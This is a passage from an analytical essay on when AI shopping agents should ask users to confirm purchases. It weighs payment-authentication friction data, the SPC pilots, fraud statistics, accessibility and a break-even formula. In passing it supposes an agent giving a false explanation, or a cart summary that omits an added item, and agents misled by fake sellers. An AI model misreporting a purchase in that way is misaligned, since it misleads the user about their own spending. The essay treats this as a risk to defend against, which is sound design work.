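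Two other studies used methods that would suit a more direct test. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) used a simulated agent that searched a home-delivery site for a list of items and added the cheapest version of each to a cart. Participants looked for errors at set points, but unlike shoppers, they knew that finding errors was their job. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people oversee recordings of a web agent on pages with manipulative designs, without telling them what the study was about. An experiment could use the shopping task with participants who don't expect errors, then show each of the four wrong purchases on a trusted screen, with and without a false explanation from the agent beforehand.

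## What confirmation costs in time and lost purchases

A clearer screen may help people catch wrong purchases, but most purchases are correct. A confirmation prompt delays those too, and some buyers never complete it. Payment companies have measured these losses for years, mostly among people shopping without an agent. Many of the companies that publish the figures also sell products meant to reduce the losses.

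### Why a payment stops at the prompt

Published figures for lost purchases often combine abandonment, technical failure and refused fraud, though only the first two harm an honest buyer. A buyer abandons a purchase by losing patience and leaving. A technical failure occurs when the notification never arrives or the device has no passkey. Refused fraud means the issuer stopped a thief, which is the purpose of the prompt.

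Arcot, a Broadcom business, runs 3-D Secure (3DS) checks for card issuers. Buyers on its network passed 79.5 percent of challenges in February 2026, according to Arcot (2026). Timeouts made up 55.4 percent of failed challenges, which suggests that about 11 in every 100 challenges timed out. A challenge could time out because the buyer gave up, the notification got lost, or a thief didn't have the cardholder's phone.

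Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026* (2026) gives challenge success rates of 75 percent in Europe and 85 percent in North America for the first seven months of 2025. Forter's *PSD2* (2026) claims that one in six genuine European customers fails or abandons 3DS, and attributes €57 billion in lost sales to this friction. Forter sells fraud prevention to merchants, so it has an interest in reporting large losses. A customer who fails at one checkout may also still pay another way. If they buy from another shop instead, the first merchant loses a sale but the customer still gets the product.

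When a sale is lost after a confirmation request, the card issuer may have declined the payment rather than the buyer abandoning it. In a 2024 experiment, Stripe requested 3DS on some US payments, and the share that succeeded fell from 87 to 82 percent. Most of those buyers saw no prompt. *The truth about 3DS and conversion* (Batra and Blujdea, 2026) explains that many US issuers took the request itself as a sign of risk and declined the payment. Batra and Blujdea both work at Stripe, which sells software for deciding when to use 3DS.

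The authentication company Entersekt (2024) complained that earlier versions of Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) returned the same error when a user cancelled, ran out of time or had no passkey, so the shop's software couldn't distinguish these cases.

### Codes, bank apps and passkeys

W3C's *Payments Update for the Berlin Group* (2023) lists several small steps in approving a payment on another device or in another app: finding the phone, waiting for a notification, opening the messages, memorising digits and returning to the payment. With a fingerprint prompt in the browser, the user presses one button and touches the sensor.

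FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) reports that sign-ins took an average of 8.5 seconds and succeeded 93 percent of the time with passkeys, compared with 31.2 seconds and 63 percent with other methods, such as emailed codes, text messages and social logins. The alliance promotes passkeys, and its figures come from member companies. People who have set up a passkey may also be better at signing in by any method. The sign-in times also don't include reading a cart, which is the part of a confirmation that could expose a wrong purchase.

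Confirmation in bank apps worked poorly at first. Finextra's *Stripe launches authentication feature for fast SCA checkout* cites a Visa estimate that conversion, the share of attempted purchases that succeed, fell 11 percent for payments following Europe's strong-authentication rules because buyers had to move between apps. But issuers and merchants were still learning at the time. In a scorecard by the payment processor Adyen in Merchant Risk Council's *PSD2 SCA Scorecards* (2021), German conversion under the newer version of 3DS rose from 59 percent in January 2021 to 72 percent in March.

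More recent figures from Stripe suggest that confirming purchases in a bank app need not lose many sales. Batra and Blujdea report in *The conversion paradox* that UK cardholders answer more than 75 percent of challenges in a bank app, mostly with a fingerprint or face scan. The UK also has the highest challenge success rate of the regulated markets they studied. French issuers challenge payments about twice as often as issuers elsewhere in the European Economic Area, yet conversion in France remains high. In France, 80 percent of challenges use biometrics and 6 percent use a one-time code, while more than half of challenges in the United States use a code sent by text message.

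These comparisons between countries don't isolate the effect of the bank's app, since French and British buyers also have more practice. Arcot's success rates for "app" and browser payments (73.4 and 80.0 percent) don't isolate it either, because in 3DS those terms normally describe where the customer is shopping. A customer in a browser may still approve the payment in a bank's app.

### The Secure Payment Confirmation pilots

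Stripe has tested SPC twice with real purchases. The first pilot ran from November 2020 to January 2021 and compared an early version with one-time codes. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation, Stripe Experiment, and Next Steps* reports that conversions rose by 8 percent with SPC and that users took less than a third as long. Fraud was negligible with both methods, so the pilot gave no evidence that SPC stopped more of it. The buyers all used Chrome on Macs with a fingerprint sensor, and most of the merchants were small or medium-sized.

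In the second pilot, in 2023, Stripe offered SPC or an ordinary passkey check, with 3DS as a fallback. According to Stripe's *Biometrics in the browser* (2023), authentication succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than with 3DS alone, and the average time fell from 36 to 12 seconds. (The slides give these times in milliseconds, evidently by mistake.) Preliminary data also showed two-thirds less fraud than with ordinary 3DS.

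Stripe measured a 7-point increase in successful authentication, which W3C later described as an increase in conversions. Issuers then approved a slightly smaller share of the payments, so the gain in completed sales may have been smaller. The success rate of over 95 percent applies only to returning users who chose the fingerprint or face check, and about half of the enrolled users didn't choose it. Stripe thought the programme had made "good users better" and had done less for buyers who struggled at checkout.

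The ordinary passkey check seemed to succeed more often than Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC), and Stripe didn't know why. The most obvious possible cause is SPC's extra dialog, which is also the only part that shows the user the amount and the payee. *Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC)* (Fisher, 2023), a presentation of usability research at Visa, describes people who touched the fingerprint sensor before pressing "Verify" in that dialog. One Windows user saw the word "Hello" beside a picture of a face and expected voice recognition. People still rated the payment step as extremely easy overall and liked not needing another device. Clearer wording might recover some of the lost payments. Removing the dialog might too, but users would then approve payments without seeing the amount or the payee.

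| Method | Average time | Success rate | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, social logins and similar | 31.2 seconds | 63% | Sign-ins (FIDO Alliance) |
| Passkey | 8.5 seconds | 93% | Sign-ins (FIDO Alliance) |
| 3DS, mixed methods | 36 seconds | 75–80% | Time from Stripe's pilot; success in Europe (Ravelin) and on Arcot's network |
| Fingerprint or face check in the browser | 12 seconds | Over 95% | Card payments; success among returning users who chose it (Stripe) |

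None of these rows covers bank apps or wallet sheets separately. Apple Pay's sheet ends with nearly the same face or fingerprint check as a passkey, so approving a payment there probably takes about as long. In an ordinary purchase, Apple Pay also saves the buyer from typing a card number and an address. An agent would fill those in anyway, so wallets may save less time when an agent makes the purchase.

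### Fraud with and without strong authentication

In Europe, the strong authentication that causes these delays is associated with less card fraud. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), compares card payments made in 2024. Within the EEA, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it, and when the merchant's payment company was outside the EEA, it was three times as high by value. The comparison includes contactless payments in physical shops, where buyers usually skip strong authentication.

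France has separate figures for domestic online card payments. They come from OSMP, the country's observatory for payment security, in OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026):

| Type of online payment, 2025 | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|
| 3DS with strong authentication | 0.06% |
| Strong authentication without 3DS | 0.05% |
| 3DS without strong authentication | 0.03% |
| Neither | 0.13% |

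Payments that went through 3DS without strong authentication have the lowest fraud rate. Payment companies exempt the payments they consider safest, so the low rate isn't evidence that asking the user causes fraud. OSMP takes the low rate as a sign that the companies choose well. The gap between 0.13 and 0.06 percent doesn't measure the effect of the prompt alone, because the payments also differ in other ways. For example, more than half of the "neither" group are charges that merchants start themselves, such as subscriptions.

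Strong authentication mainly stops people who have stolen a card number, and does much less when a fraudster persuades the real customer to approve the payment. The EBA and ECB attribute more than half of the value of fraudulent bank transfers to manipulation of the payer. OSMP estimates this kind of fraud in France by adding fraudulent online-banking transfers to fraudulent card payments made with strong authentication. The total reached €516 million in 2025, up 34 percent from the year before, including €140 million from cards.

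A purchase by an agent with a false story about the payee falls under this second kind of fraud, so the halved fraud rate doesn't predict how many bad agent purchases a bank's prompt would stop. Fraud statistics also leave out unwanted purchases from honest shops, such as the beans. OSMP plans to work in 2027 on giving customers clearer terms in the 3DS window when they authorise later charges by a merchant, which could help with the bean subscription. Its programme for 2026 and 2027 also covers the security of shopping through AI agents.

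### When the user isn't there to answer

Payment companies' figures mostly describe buyers who are already at the checkout. Batra and Blujdea note that 3DS assumes the cardholder is part of the purchase, and an agent may need an answer at a much less convenient time for the cardholder.

Suppose the $80 grinder comes back into stock at three in the morning, and the shop holds a cart for 15 minutes. The user wakes at seven, approves the purchase, and finds that the grinder has sold out. A faster fingerprint check would not have helped, because the user was asleep. Decoupled authentication lets the issuer wait hours for a reply, but the shop would still release the cart after 15 minutes.

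*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) offers a mathematical model with separate costs for waiting, for interrupting the person with a question, and for the time the person takes to answer. The waiting cost builds up each period and is higher for urgent tasks. In the grinder example, the item may sell out during the wait, the notification may wake the user, and reading the cart takes perhaps 12 seconds. If the agent withdraws the question once the grinder has sold out, it saves the user those 12 seconds, but the notification may already have woken them.

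A price can expire too. If the user approves $80 for the grinder but the shop's offer ends overnight and it now costs $84, the user has to approve again. The agent should therefore tell the user when the offer ends, and the prompt should close at that time. For scarce goods, limits the user approved in advance may be the only practical choice.

Even a user who is awake may lose track of the conversation while confirming a purchase. Someone discussing grinders with an agent on a phone has to leave the chat, open the bank's app, approve the purchase, and come back. The chat platform can help by saving the conversation and returning the user to the same place. It shouldn't treat the user's silence in the meantime as approval or refusal.

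Asking only at the end can also waste time, because a mistake found at the payment screen may force the agent to repeat the search. *When Should Users Check?* tested mid-task confirmation with 48 people. The mid-task checks cut completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. A shopping agent could ask which grinder the user wants before it fills the cart, but it would still need approval for the finished order.

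That approach makes sense for a long search, but repeated questions become a burden. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an "interruption budget" and counts a question more heavily against it if the question demands a lot of the user or has little justification. By that measure too, one prompt with a complete cart is better than several small ones.

### People who can't complete the prompt

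An average completion time doesn't show how many people can't use a method at all. A one-time code is hard for someone who can't remember six digits while switching screens. W3C's accessibility guidelines for websites, WCAG 2.2, say that a login shouldn't depend on remembering or copying out a code unless the site offers an alternative or some help, such as letting people paste the code. Short time limits are a problem for people who type slowly or use a screen reader. Some of Arcot's timeouts may involve these users.

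Biometrics avoid the typing but exclude other people, such as those who can't hold a phone in front of their face, give a readable fingerprint or double-press a side button. These users need a PIN or another method that works with their assistive equipment and that the agent can't access. Android Protected Confirmation may not open while accessibility services are running, including the screen readers that blind users rely on.

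A sighted user can glance at the total and the monthly charge in a cart, while a screen-reader user hears the fields one after another. The cart should list those two amounts and the payee first, so that screen-reader users don't have to listen to a long delivery policy before learning about a subscription.

The FIDO Alliance found that 93 percent of accounts at the companies contributing to its index could use a passkey, but only 36 percent had one. A shop that offers agents only a passkey prompt would therefore turn away many customers or make them enrol in the middle of a purchase, which Visa's testers found confusing.

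People without a recent phone need another way to confirm purchases. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the Payment Services Regulation would forbid banks from making strong authentication depend on owning a smartphone. A text message works on an old phone but usually shows few details of the purchase. A small device from the bank with its own screen and keypad is slower, but it can show the amount and payee, and the agent can't operate it. Having an alternative matters especially to people who use an agent because ordinary checkout pages are difficult for them, since they lose the benefit of the agent if they can't complete the confirmation.

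### Who wants to approve payments

*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey in which 56 percent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorise payments. Many people are evidently happy to let an agent shop for them but want to approve the payment themselves.

The answers don't show how often those people would want a prompt. Someone who rejects the general idea of an agent authorising payments may still accept it for a $6 packet of filters, and someone who accepts the idea may want to be asked about a $900 coffee machine. But the survey suggests that a prompt isn't purely a nuisance. A user who would otherwise worry about the agent's spending may find the reassurance worth 12 seconds, even if the cart is always right.

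### A break-even rule

Whether to ask about a particular purchase depends on how the prompt's expected benefit compares with its expected cost. For the user, it is worth showing if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × a × V

The left side is the loss that the prompt prevents on average. The right side adds the user's time to the expected cost of losing a good purchase. The values below are illustrative, not measurements:

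| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the purchase is wrong | 0.5% |
| d | Chance that the user catches a wrong purchase | 40% |
| L | Loss avoided by catching it | $95 |
| c | Cost of the user's time | $0.06 |
| a | Chance that the prompt loses a good purchase | 2% |
| V | What the purchase is worth to the user beyond its price | $10 |

The $0.06 is 12 seconds at $18 an hour. V is much less than the price because a user who doesn't get the grinder keeps the $80.

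With these numbers, if the loss is $95, such as an order paid to a fake shop that never delivers, the benefit is 0.005 × 0.4 × $95, or $0.19. The cost is $0.06 + 0.995 × 0.02 × $10, or about $0.26, so the prompt isn't quite worth it. If the loss is $300, for instance because nobody notices the $15 bean subscription for 20 months, the benefit rises to $0.60, well above the cost. The size of today's charge is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should ask for confirmation.

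Surfaces differ in how likely the user is to catch the problem. The next table changes only d and keeps the cost at $0.26. The detection rates are assumptions for a hidden item, since the experiments on what people notice don't provide one for each screen:

| Surface | Assumed d | Benefit if L = $95 | Benefit if L = $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by an agent that leaves out the item | 0% | $0 | $0 |
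| Total and payee only | 20% | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Full list of items | 40% | $0.19 | $0.60 |
| List that highlights the added item | 60% | $0.29 | $0.90 |

Reading a false summary is never worth the time. On trusted screens, better information lowers the loss at which a prompt becomes worthwhile, from about $260 with only a total to $130 with a full list and $86 with the highlighted item.

In practice the costs differ too. Suppose a bank's app shows only the total and payee, takes 36 seconds and loses 5 percent of good purchases. The prompt then costs about $0.68 and is worth using only if a bad purchase would lose more than roughly $680. The same app with a list of goods would break even at about half that. This comparison understates the value of the bank's app if the danger is a changed cart, because the bank can block that without the user noticing anything, so d would be higher than 20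 percent.

The result is very sensitive to *a*. If every timeout on Arcot's network were a lost good purchase, *a* would be about 11 percent, and even the full list would need a loss of around $600 to break even. But many of those users probably tried again, and some were thieves. To apply the rule, a platform should measure how many honest users still lack the product a day later, instead of counting failed prompts.

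There is no good public estimate of p for agents' purchases either. In the example with the $95 loss, the prompt becomes worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.7 percent, only slightly above the assumed value. p may be well below that when the agent is on a familiar shop's site, and far above it when the agent has just found an unknown seller through a coupon page. It makes sense to ask for confirmation more often in the second case, just as European payment companies already exempt low-risk payments.

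The formula also treats each prompt separately. If frequent prompts make people less attentive, an unnecessary one today lowers d tomorrow and so costs more than $0.26. A possible refund reduces L for the user, which makes a prompt worth less to them. The EBA and ECB report that users bore 38 percent of losses from card fraud in 2024 and about 85 percent of losses from bank transfer fraud, so a prompt is usually worth more to the user before a transfer than before a card payment. A refund is less likely, though, if the user approved the beans without noticing them.

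A merchant would show the confirmation prompt less often than the user would want, so it shouldn't be the only one to decide when the prompt appears. Stripe's software, as Batra and Blujdea describe it, compares 20 ways of handling a payment and picks the one with the highest expected profit for the merchant. With a 20 percent margin on the grinder, a lost sale costs the shop $16, while a bean subscription that the user overlooks brings it money every month.
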